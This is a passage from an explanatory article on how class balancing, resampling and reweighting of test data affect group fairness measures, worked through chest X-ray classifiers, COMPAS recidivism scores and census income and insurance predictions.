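The gap could have disappeared because of a change in age, the mix of diseases or the threshold. Equal prevalence alone cannot explain it, because randomly duplicating or discarding X-rays within each class does not change the expected recall or false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

Age matters if the network makes more errors at some ages than at others. A group's false positive rate is an average over ages:

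FPR of the group = sum over ages of (share of the group's negatives at that age × FPR at that age)

Balancing the classes leaves the age shares unchanged, but matching on age changes them. In this invented example, the network treats Black and White patients of the same age identically:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR for "no finding" | 0.36 | 0.16 | |
| Share of White patients' negatives | 20% | 80% | FPR = 0.20 |
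| Share of Black patients' negatives | 35% | 65% | FPR = 0.23 |

Giving both groups the same age distribution removes the gap. A difference of 0.20 between ages is realistic. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about that size in MIMIC-CXR between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80, for a model that matches X-rays with text.

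The mix of diseases can have a similar effect, because the negatives for "no finding" include every patient with any of the listed conditions. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks wrongly classified as healthy were less likely than other sick patients to have an effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion, so effusions seem relatively hard to overlook. In the CheXpert test data, effusions appear in 44% of White patients' X-rays with a finding and 37% of Black patients'. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures are 38% and 26%.

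Glocker and colleagues appear to have used one resampled test set from each collection for both labels. If resampling equalized the prevalence of effusion as well as of "no finding", a larger share of the Black patients who were negative for "no finding" would have had effusions. Their false positive rate for "no finding" could then have fallen even without matching on age. Balancing a single binary label does not change the error rates, but balancing two together can, because it can change the mix of patients among the negatives.

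### Where the threshold was set

Glocker and colleagues write that they set each network's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.20 on the whole patient population. It is unclear from this whether they kept that threshold for the resampled data or chose a new one, but the results suggest a new one. The three groups' false positive rates average 0.20 in all four resampled comparisons. Weighting the groups' original rates equally would have given averages of 0.21 and 0.20 for "no finding" in the two collections, and 0.19 in both for effusion.

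A new threshold can't explain why the gap disappeared. Changing a shared threshold moves every group's false positive rate in the same direction, so it could not have lowered the rate for Black patients by 0.03 while leaving the other two groups at 0.20. On CheXpert, lowering the average rate from 0.21 to 0.20 would account for only about 0.01 of that fall.

But a new threshold would affect how to interpret the fall. In the invented example, the auditor could match ages by making the Black sample older, which would bring both groups to 0.20. Or the auditor could make the White sample younger, which would bring both to 0.23, and then use a stricter threshold to lower both to 0.20. The published table would look the same in either case, so the change from 0.23 to 0.20 shows that the groups converged, but not whether errors became rarer among the sampled Black patients or more common among the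 sampled White patients.

An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by making the changes one at a time. If the threshold stays the same, balancing a single label within each group should change recall and the false positive rate only by chance. A larger change would suggest a mistake or an unintended change in the mix of patients. The auditor can then match on age and finally choose a new threshold.

### Networks trained at the other hospital

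Glocker and colleagues ran each network on the other collection's original test set, because a bias learned from one hospital's records might not appear in a network trained on another's.

| Tested on | Trained on | FPR for "no finding": White, Black | Recall for effusion: White, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.77, 0.71 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.74, 0.69 |
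| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.84, 0.79 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.82, 0.75 |

The performance gaps between groups depended much more on the test set than on the training set. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the gaps come from the composition of the test sets and not from bias in the networks.

The experiment rules out a bias specific to one hospital, but both networks could have learned a bias that the two collections share. In both collections, Black patients are younger than White patients, more often have no finding and less often have an effusion. The same software extracted the labels in both. The agreement between the two networks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as it was for the models built on CLIP.

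The direction of the gaps also fits the idea that the networks learned how common each label was in each group. "No finding" is more common among Black patients than White patients, and Black patients have both higher recall and a higher false positive rate for that label. Effusion is less common among Black patients, and both rates are lower. Asian patients fit the idea less well, because in MIMIC-CXR they are labeled "no finding" slightly more often than White patients, but both of their rates are slightly lower. Differences in age or in the mix of diseases could produce the same pattern for Black patients, so it doesn't prove that the networks use race.

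### What a vanished gap means for patients

In the original CheXpert test set, 2,434 X-rays from Black patients showed some finding. At a false positive rate of 0.23, the network called about 560 of them healthy, about 70 more than it would have at 0.20. The network still made those errors even if the gap disappears after matching on age.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated the objection about prevalence. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable when disease prevalence differs, because a group whose illnesses a network misses more often is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. This claim about harm is compatible with Glocker and colleagues' claim about what causes the gap. An audit can report rates both in the actual population and after matching.

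If Black and White patients of the same age have the same error rates, the hospital should find out why the network overlooks disease in younger patients rather than set a separate threshold for Black patients. In the invented example, lowering Black patients' overall false positive rate to 0.20 would give them a lower rate than White patients of the same age, while the rate for young White patients would remain 0.36. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also raise the practical objections that separate thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups, that each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and that patients don't always report their race consistently.

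On the original CheXpert data, the published rates imply that 27% of "no finding" results were correct for White patients and 32% for Black patients. This precision is higher for Black patients only because a larger share of them had no finding. At equal prevalence, it would be slightly higher for White patients, because their ratio of recall to false positive rate is 3.95, compared with 3.65 for Black patients.

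Even if balancing the sample removes a gap, the network may still use race or age. For example, a network that uses signs of youth as a shortcut for predicting "healthy" could show no gap between races matched on age, because it would treat young patients of every race alike. An audit would have to compare age groups to find that shortcut.

### Gaps that survived rebalancing

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared error rates between patient groups before and after rebalancing the test set. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study. Before rebalancing, error rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The researchers then gave every combination of age and race the same share of the test set and the same disease prevalence. This narrowed some gaps,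 including the one between races for "no finding", but other significant gaps remained.

Yang and colleagues conclude that differences in prevalence are only part of the explanation. This is probably right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because they measured gaps in false positive and false negative rates, which equal prevalence would not have changed. The gap between races probably narrowed because the groups now had the same ages. That can't explain why one of the gaps between age groups, for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), also narrowed. The threshold may have contributed, because Yang and colleagues chose it to maximize F1 separately for each dataset, and the best threshold for F1 changes with prevalence.

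Their other experiments give better evidence that the networks themselves contribute to the gaps between groups. Among many trained networks, those whose internal features better predicted a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age with "no finding" and 0.71 for race with effusion. For cardiomegaly, standard training produced a gap of 20 percentage points in missed cases between the youngest and oldest groups. Some networks trained to hide group membership, or to do better on the worst-served group, closed that gap with a similar AUROC. Because all of these networks were evaluated on the same test set, its composition alone can't explain a gap that only some of them had. However, fairer networks for "no finding" had worse average precision and larger differences in calibration between groups.

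The gap between groups also depends on which patients are tested. One network that predicts "no finding" had almost equal false positive rates for men and women on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which left it 3.2 points higher for women.

A balanced test set can also show differences between networks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, resampled CheXpert as before to compare their earlier network with three built on a foundation model, a large network that developers adapt to particular tasks. They measured performance as recall minus the false positive rate. For the networks built on the foundation model, performance on effusion was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups, and on "no finding" it was about 7% lower for women.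 The earlier network had smaller disparities on the same sample, so the extra disparity must come from the networks.

### Groups that the records don't name

Auditors can balance samples only on recorded characteristics. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for groups that hospital records might not reveal. They trained a network to detect cardiomegaly on an extended version of CheXpert and tested it on 22,281 X-rays. They then clustered the test images into 15 groups, using the network's predictions and image features from CLIP.

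| | Groups from recorded data | Groups found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cardiomegaly | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Recall | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The method of forming the groups can explain part of the wide range in recall. The different class ratios can't explain it, and all groups had the same threshold, 0.5. Sorting X-rays by whether their scores were above or below 0.5 would produce one group with a recall of 1 and another with a recall of 0, however good the network was. The clustering program also used the scores to form groups, though less crudely, and the group with a recall of 0.98 consists largely of images with high scores. Its specificity is 0.02, so the network flagged nearly everyone in it, sick or healthy.

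That group also had the lowest AUROC, 0.67, which was the only one that differed significantly from the rest of the data. The group with a recall of 0.10, give or take about 0.10, contained many men with a high body mass index and had an AUROC of 0.77. The clusters are useful for deciding which X-rays a specialist should inspect. Their range of recall isn't directly comparable to the range for groups defined by race or sex, because the clusters, unlike those groups, depend on the network's scores.

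Recall for cardiomegaly was 0.60 for Black patients and 0.43 for White patients, while specificity was 0.89 and 0.94, respectively. AUROC was nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. The published accuracies imply that roughly 21% of Black patients and 14% of White patients were labeled with cardiomegaly. As with "no finding" and effusion, both recall and the false positive rate were higher in the group where the label was more common.

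The clusters were most strongly associated with how the hospital had taken the X-ray. The heart looks larger when the beam passes from front to back than from back to front, which makes cardiomegaly harder to judge. Recall was 0.46 for front-to-back images and 0.59 for back-to-front ones. If one racial group had more front-to-back images than another, a gap between them could remain after matching on age and disease, even if the network treated similar images alike. Also matching on image type would test this explanation. However, some clusters, including one in which the network found only 22% of cases, had no strong link to anything in the records.

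## Recidivism scores and groups with different base rates

The best-known dispute about groups with different base rates concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica matched two years of these scores with criminal records to see who had a new arrest within two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a flag. The positive class is people with a new arrest, and a false positive is a flagged defendant without one.

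| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest / no new arrest | 1,901 / 1,795 | 966 / 1,488 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| TP, FN | 1,369, 532 | 505, 461 |
| FP, TN | 805, 990 | 349, 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 0.448 | 0.235 |
| False negative rate | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| Precision | 0.630 | 0.591 |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, both reported correct figures but disagreed about whether the tool was biased. ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe replied that flags were about equally reliable in both groups. Precision was 0.04 higher for Black defendants, a difference of about two standard errors.

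### Why similar precision means different error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Take n defendants with base rate p. There are pn positives, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the precision, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)n negatives gives the false positive rate:

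FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest, p / (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| False flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| Recall, 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| False positive rate (product) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

If precision and recall had been the same in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The tool's higher recall for Black defendants widened that difference, and its slightly higher precision for them narrowed it. When base rates differ, a tool with equal precision in both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both, unless it produces no false positives.

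A developer can choose which measure to equalize, but the choice can make other errors more common. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same precision (0.59) and false positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would miss around 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 28% now. She suggests that letting precision differ may be preferable, at least in some cases.

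*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, by Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), adds the share of each group that a classifier flags, which New York's hiring audits must report. That share is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their shares differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier does no better than chance. In an invented example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank preselects 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, both among experienced workers, of whom 33% would repay, and among young workers, of whom 10% would. Selection rates and error rates are equal across the groups, but the bank's method is no better than choosing applicants at random.

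### Balancing the COMPAS data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a mistake in how the reporters built their two-year Broward County data set had distorted its class ratio before anyone tried to balance it. The reporters correctly left out people scored after April 1, 2014 who had no new arrest, because two years had not yet passed, but they kept people scored after that date who had been arrested again. This added 998 positives and no negatives, which raised the overall base rate from 36% to 45%.

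The mistake changed the class ratio much as undersampling the negatives would. Among people with a new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998 extra cases and 63% of the rest, so the error rates hardly changed, but precision did. The last row below shows what would happen if an auditor balanced the classes within each group.

| Data | Base rate: Black, white | Precision: Black, white | FPR: Black, white |
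|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51%, 39% | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.448, 0.235 |
| Without the 998 extra cases | 43%, 30% | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.448, 0.235 |
| Original, balanced within each group | 50%, 50% | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.448, 0.235 |

Balancing reverses the gap in precision, the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, which would suggest that flags are less reliable for Black defendants. Balancing the corrected data gives the same two precision values, because the correction barely changes recall or the false positive rate.

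The false positive rates stay the same on average because the auditor discards people at random within a class. Among white defendants, the auditor would remove 522 people with no new arrest. Among Black defendants, people with a new arrest are the majority, so the auditor would remove 106 of them instead.

Despite the balanced gap, COMPAS separates the two classes about equally well in both groups by two measures. ProPublica found that the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 62.5% of the time for white and 62.3% for Black defendants. Balanced accuracy is 0.644 for white and 0.636 for Black defendants. The same threshold flags 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, so it acts as a stricter cutoff for white defendants, and a stricter cutoff tends to raise precision and lower recall.

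COMPAS has a higher F1 score for Black defendants than for white defendants, both on the original data (0.67 to 0.55) and after balancing (0.66 to 0.59). From the same balanced sample, an auditor using F1 could report that COMPAS works better for Black defendants, while one using precision could report that it works better for white defendants.

### The sum of the gaps

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation that explains why the precision gap reversed. Let Δ stand for a gap between groups, here the value for Black defendants minus the value for white defendants. Let FOR be the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who turn out to be positive. Then

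w₁ΔPPV + w₂ΔFOR + (PPV − FOR) × (w₃ΔTPR + w₄ΔFPR) = MSE × D

The weights w are positive and depend on how many people in each group are flagged, unflagged, positive or negative. PPV and FOR without a Δ are the values for both groups together. MSE is the mean squared error from predicting each person's outcome with the overall arrest rate among people with the same flag status. D is the Black share of the positives minus the Black share of the negatives.

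In the original COMPAS data, Black defendants make up 66% of the positives and 55% of the negatives, so D is about 0.116. The MSE is 0.226, so the gaps must add up to 0.026. All four gaps are positive, and slightly more than half of the total comes from the gaps in recall and the false positive rate, with the rest from the gaps in precision and the false omission rate.

After balancing within groups, D is zero, so the gaps must cancel. Recall and the false positive rate are still higher for Black defendants, so precision, the false omission rate or both must now be lower for them. Both are lower, with a false omission rate of 0.34 compared with 0.38. Equal base rates allow every gap to be zero but don't guarantee it.

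Elzayn and Goldin also trained their own models on the COMPAS data. Adding features made the models more accurate and reduced the sum. Methods designed to reduce one gap tended to enlarge another, and they increased the sum when they made the model less accurate. Balancing the test data brings the sum to zero without changing any predictions, so a zero sum is poor evidence of fairness, especially since large gaps in opposite directions can add up to zero.

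### Base rates from 8% to 83%

In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li (2024) varied the base rate in the Broward County data much further. The starting sample had 6,214 people, 2,775 of them positive. Li repeatedly removed 30 random positives and added 30 randomly drawn negatives, until 8% of the sample was positive. Starting again from the original sample, Li did the opposite until 83% was positive. This produced 156 data sets of the same size, with nearly constant correlations between the variables.

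Li compared five common kinds of model and a random guesser. The models predicted new arrests from seven facts about each defendant, including age, sex and criminal record, but not the COMPAS score. Li trained on 80% of the data, tested on the other 20%, and calculated most measures at a threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | As the base rate rose from 8% to 83% |
|---|---|
| Recall | Rose from almost 0 to almost 1 |
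| Specificity | Fell from almost 1 to almost 0 |
| Precision | Rose, with large fluctuations at low base rates |
| F1 | Rose steadily |
| Balanced accuracy | Highest near 50%, lower at both ends |
| Accuracy | Lowest near 50%, higher at both ends |
| Area under the ROC curve | Nearly constant |

The area under the ROC curve also ranked the models most consistently. Logistic regression's rank, for example, had a variance across the data sets of 0.42 by this measure and 2.2 by F1.

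Resampling changed recall and specificity in Li's study but left the error rates in the COMPAS table unchanged, because Li's procedure altered the training data as well as the test data. Random resampling within classes cannot push a fixed model's recall to almost zero, so Li must have refitted the models for each data set. A model trained on 8% positives rarely predicts a probability above 0.5, so it flags hardly anyone.

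The F1 of a fixed model can be estimated from the published error rates. On the original data, the gradient boosting model had a recall of 0.603 and a false positive rate of 0.241, which gave an F1 of 0.64. If those rates stayed constant, F1 would be 0.28 at a base rate of 8% and 0.73 at 83%. With refitting, F1 goes from near zero to about 0.91 over the same range, and 0.91 is the value for a model that flags everyone. Changing the test data alone therefore has a large effect on F1, but the experiment exaggerates that effect because it also refits the model.

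Li attributes the stability of the area under the ROC curve to its use of every threshold. The class ratio would not affect the area for a fixed model anyway. For refitted models, the stable area suggests that a new base rate mostly moved all the scores up or down without changing their order much.

The ranking of the models is less certain. At the extremes, at least 40% of the larger class were repeated cases. If Li split the data after adding the repeated cases, as the description suggests, some people appeared in both the training and test data. This would favor flexible models such as random forests, which can memorize individual cases. The study also has no results by race, so we can't tell from it how gaps between groups would have changed.

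### Should an audit equalize base rates?

Li argues that an evaluation should measure a model's intrinsic performance. Developers often test the same model on samples from different periods, and they don't want its score to change just because arrests became more or less common. The same reasoning can apply to two groups. If precision differs only because one group has a higher base rate, a developer can't learn from the difference where the model needs improvement.

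Separating the model's errors from the base rate is reasonable, but recall and the false positive rate already do that. For COMPAS, both rates are much higher for Black defendants, which balanced precision does not show.

Balanced precision can also mislead the people who use the score. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, treats detention as a decision under uncertainty, in which the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If correct decisions cost nothing, his formula says to detain only when the probability of a new arrest exceeds

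cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a needless detention is 1.5 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again, detention is justified only when the probability of a new arrest is above 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. In the corrected data, 55% of flagged Black defendants and 49% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag alone would not justify detention in either group. The balanced figures of 62% and 69% would seem to justify it in both, but the balanced population is artificial, so these figures don't apply to the defendants whom judges in Broward County see.

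A stronger argument for balancing is that the recorded base rates may be unfair. They count arrests, and police may arrest a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another. An auditor who accepts the recorded difference would then be treating a difference in policing as a difference in reoffending. Equalizing the base rates removes the recorded difference from the comparison of precision, but it also removes any real difference in reoffending, and it does not correct individual labels that are wrong.

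### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

Balancing leaves the false positive gap in place, but Long argues that such a gap is not in itself unfair. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course with the same rubric. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and B is the positive class.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve a B / an A | 10 / 20 | 20 / 10 |
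| Bs given, and how many are wrong | 10, 2 | 20, 4 |
| Precision of a B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 2 / 20 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Precision after balancing the classes | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but received a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded him the same way there and a B would have carried the same 20% chance of error. If nobody in a group has a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that their own group is treated unfairly, so the procedure isn't unfair to that group. The last row shows that an auditor who balanced the classes would find a large gap in precision, even though the teacher's Bs were equally reliable in both sections.

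Long also points out that equalizing false positive rates would require the teacher to grade Section 2 more leniently or Section 1 more harshly. The consequences are worse if a high score brings a benefit. If a program gave cash to defendants at high risk of a new arrest, equalizing the rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants. Some of them would then get nothing while white defendants with the same risk received money.

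One reply is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike, a principle Elzayn and Goldin call horizontal equity. Two defendants who will not reoffend are alike in what COMPAS is meant to predict, yet COMPAS is more likely to flag the Black defendant. Long accepts the principle when the facts are known. For example, if the organizers of a caving trip know who is short enough to go but have too few places, they should give each of those people the same chance. But a judge doesn't know who will reoffend, and can only treat people with the same estimated risk alike.

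The disagreement is about what counts as Filbert's risk. Among students who received a B, the chance of error was 20% in both sections. But among students who deserved an A, the chance of receiving a B was 40% in Section 2 and 10% in Section 1. Filbert's own paper would have earned the same grade in either section, so Long is right that moving would not have helped him. But the papers that deserved an A in Section 2 must have looked more like B papers to the teacher. They may have been closer to the borderline, or the rubric may have penalized a style that was common in Section 2 but unrelated to quality. Only the second explanation would give Filbert grounds for complaint, and we can't determine from the false positive rates which one is correct.

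In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged as high risk were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and whether the charge was a misdemeanor, they were still 1.72 times as high. Differences in age and criminal record therefore explain part of the gap. The rest could come from other information that COMPAS uses, but the regression doesn't show whether using it is justified.

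She also calculated what the gap costs people. If flagged defendants receive a penalty t_max and all others t_min, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who don't reoffend is

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR_Black − FPR_white)

If a flag led to 30 days in jail and a low score led to release, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants with no new arrest. This harm is real whether or not the procedure was fair to each individual. Long partly allows for it by accepting that false positives may do more damage in a community that already has many, which could justify a higher threshold for its members. In his view, the reason for the higher threshold would be the greater harm, not the unequal rates themselves.

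### Arrests as labels

ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations, but a judge wants to know who will commit another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that in 2015 police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people labeled negative in the data may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

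In an invented audit, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and half of each group reoffends. In both groups, the classifier flags 70% of those who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. Police catch 80% of reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B, regardless of their scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives / negatives | 400 / 600 | 300 / 700 |
| People who reoffended among recorded negatives | 100 (17%) | 200 (29%) |
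| Recorded recall | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Recorded precision, all data | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Recorded precision, classes balanced | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| True precision | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Balancing shrinks the precision gap from 0.14 to 0.03, but the precision values for both groups remain too low. Among recorded negatives drawn at random, about 17% in group A and 29% in group B actually reoffended. When the classifier correctly flags one of these people, the audit counts a false positive. Reweighting has the same limitation because it gives every recorded negative in a group the same weight, whether the label is right or wrong.

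The measured false positive rate is higher in group B, where police catch a smaller share of reoffenders, although the true rate is 0.30 in both groups. If police in Broward County caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, the same effect would make the published gap in false positive rates too small. Wrongful arrests could also distort the gap, because a flagged person who is arrested without having reoffended counts as a correct prediction.

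An auditor who knew the arrest rate among reoffenders in each group could correct the figures. In group B, 210 flagged people had a new arrest. Dividing by the group's arrest rate of 0.6 gives 350 flagged people who reoffended, so 150 of the 500 flags were wrong and precision was 0.70. The auditor can't get these rates from national figures on solved crimes, because those figures count crimes rather than people, and someone who commits several crimes has several chances of being caught. The correction also assumes that the chance of arrest doesn't depend on the score. This is doubtful for COMPAS, which probably uses earlier arrests to predict later ones. If police watch some neighborhoods more closely, people who live there will have higher scores and more new arrests, and the auditor will count this agreement as accuracy.

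## Reweighting the test data: income and insurance predictions from the US census

When an auditor balances positives and negatives within each group, the groups have the same share of positives but may still differ in age, schooling or anything else that makes people easier or harder to classify. Pfohl and colleagues developed a more general adjustment. The auditor chooses a variable V, weights the test data so that V has the same distribution on both sides of a comparison, and checks whether the performance gap remains. They tried this on simulated data and on predictions of income and insurance coverage from US census records.

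### Weighting the population to resemble one group

The method compares each group with the whole population, which includes the group itself. To examine group a, the auditor gives every person in the test data a weight

w ∝ P(group a | V)

This is the share of people with the same value of V who belong to group a. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to P(V | group a) / P(V), so the weights turn the population's distribution of V into the group's. The auditor then computes

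T = performance in group a − performance in the weighted population

If T is zero, the group does exactly as well as the population would with the group's distribution of V.

Suppose V is the true class, and take the two groups from the audit by hand. Group A has 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives, Group B has 100 and 1,900, and the classifier flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives in both. These are the weights for examining B:

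| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 2,100 | 9,900 |
| People in B | 100 | 1,900 |
| Weight, P(B \| class) | 0.048 | 0.192 |
| Weighted population | 100 | 1,900 |
| Flagged in the population | 1,680 | 990 |
| Flagged after weighting | 80 | 190 |

Precision is 0.629 in the unweighted population and 0.296 in B. In the weighted population it is also 0.296 (80 / 270), so T is zero and the class ratio accounts for the whole difference.

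If the classifier wrongly flags only 5% of B's negatives, B's precision is 0.457, 0.195 below the population's. Weighting lowers the population's precision to 0.318, so T is +0.139 and B does better, as it did when the auditor balanced the classes within groups. For A, T is only −0.022, because A makes up five sixths of the population it is compared with. The size of T is therefore not directly comparable between large and small groups.

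The auditor finds the weights for the true class by counting. For a variable V with many possible values, Pfohl and colleagues train a second classifier to predict group membership from V and use its probabilities as weights.

### Features, true class or score

The natural candidates for V are the features the model uses, the true class and the model's score. V explains the gaps if, among people with the same V, scores and true classes have the same joint distribution in every group. T is then zero for every measure calculated from scores and true classes, including precision and F1. Whether V meets this condition depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model uses group membership.

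Under label shift, if a model uses only the features, the scores of positives have the same distribution in every group, and so do the scores of negatives. Matching the groups on the true class therefore removes every gap between them, however good the model is.

In the opposite case, covariate shift, features are distributed differently across groups, but people with the same features are equally likely to be positive regardless of group. If a model uses only these features, matching the groups on them removes every gap between the groups.

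Matching on the score works if a given score corresponds to the same chance of being positive in every group. The best possible model that uses group membership always meets this condition, because its score is the true probability given the features and the group. Without group membership, even the best possible model is guaranteed to meet it only under covariate shift.

The table shows which choice of V is guaranteed to explain the gaps.

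| How the groups differ | Any model without group membership | Best possible model without group membership | Best possible model with group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features | Features or score | Features or score |
| Label shift | True class | True class | Score |
| Other differences | None | None | Score |

The last row includes a disease that causes different symptoms in men and women, and an outcome that is more common in one group even among people with the same features. If a model uses group membership but predicts imperfectly, none of the three choices is guaranteed to work in any row.

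V can also combine several variables. When Glocker and colleagues resampled chest X-rays, they matched on age and disease together.

### How class balancing can create a gap

Undersampling to equal classes within each group matches the groups on the true class alone, at a common prevalence of 50%. It is guaranteed to remove a gap in precision or F1 only if the groups differ by label shift alone and the model does not use group membership.

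In this invented example of covariate shift, the chance of a high income in both groups is 10% for people with little schooling, 40% for those with a middling amount and 80% for those with a lot. The model predicts these chances exactly and flags anyone above 50%, so it flags only the people with a lot of schooling. Of the 1,000 people in Group A, 200 have little schooling, 300 a middling amount and 500 a lot. Group B also has 1,000 people, but the numbers are 500, 300 and 200.

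| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.485 | 0.060 | 0.800 |
| Population, unweighted | 0.644 | 0.124 | 0.800 |
| Population, weighted on true class | 0.644 | 0.124 | 0.719 |
| Population, weighted on schooling | 0.485 | 0.060 | 0.800 |

Weighting on schooling reproduces all of B's results. Weighting on the true class does not change the gaps in recall and the false positive rate, but it creates a gap in precision. An auditor who undersampled to equal classes within each group would find a precision of 0.77 in A and 0.89 in B, although the true precision is 0.80 in both and no model could predict better from schooling.

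Switching to a measure that ignores the class ratio does not solve this. AUROC is lower in A (0.80) than in B (0.81) because A has fewer people with little schooling, whose incomes are the easiest to predict. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) similarly shows in simulations that the AUROC and accuracy of ideal predictors change with the population because the task becomes harder or easier.

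### Label shift when the model knows the group

Pfohl and colleagues simulated each kind of difference with two groups and a single feature. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on another 20,000. The values of T generally matched the theory.

In their simulation of label shift, half of one group is positive and 10% of the other. The feature averages +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with the same spread in both groups. These settings are enough to calculate how the best possible models would perform at a threshold of 0.5, if the groups are equal in size:

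| | Without group membership: 50% group, 10% group | With group membership: 50% group, 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.46 |
| False positive rate | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.16, 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.90, 0.51 | 0.84, 0.74 |
| Precision after balancing the classes | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.96 |
| Wrong decisions | 18%, 10% | 16%, 7% |

The model that uses group membership requires stronger evidence to flag someone from the group with few positives. It makes fewer mistakes in both groups but fails the class-balanced comparison. An auditor who used that comparison to choose between the models would pick the one that makes more mistakes in both groups. That choice might still be right if missed positives were especially harmful, because using group membership lowers recall in the 10% group from 0.72 to 0.46.

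In the simulations, group membership improved predictions whenever it provided information about the outcome that the features did not. Pfohl and colleagues measured this with log loss, which penalizes predicted probabilities that are far from the actual outcome. Recall and specificity did not always improve, because a gain in one often came with a loss in the other.

### Income and public insurance in California

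Pfohl and colleagues took their real data from Californian records in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. They used two prediction tasks from *Retiring Adult* (2021), a collection of census datasets for fairness research. One task is to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year, from features such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours. The other is to predict whether someone aged 65 or younger with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance, from features such as disability, citizenship and employment.

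| Group | People in income data | Earning over $50,000 | People in insurance data | With public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |

"Other" combines American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.

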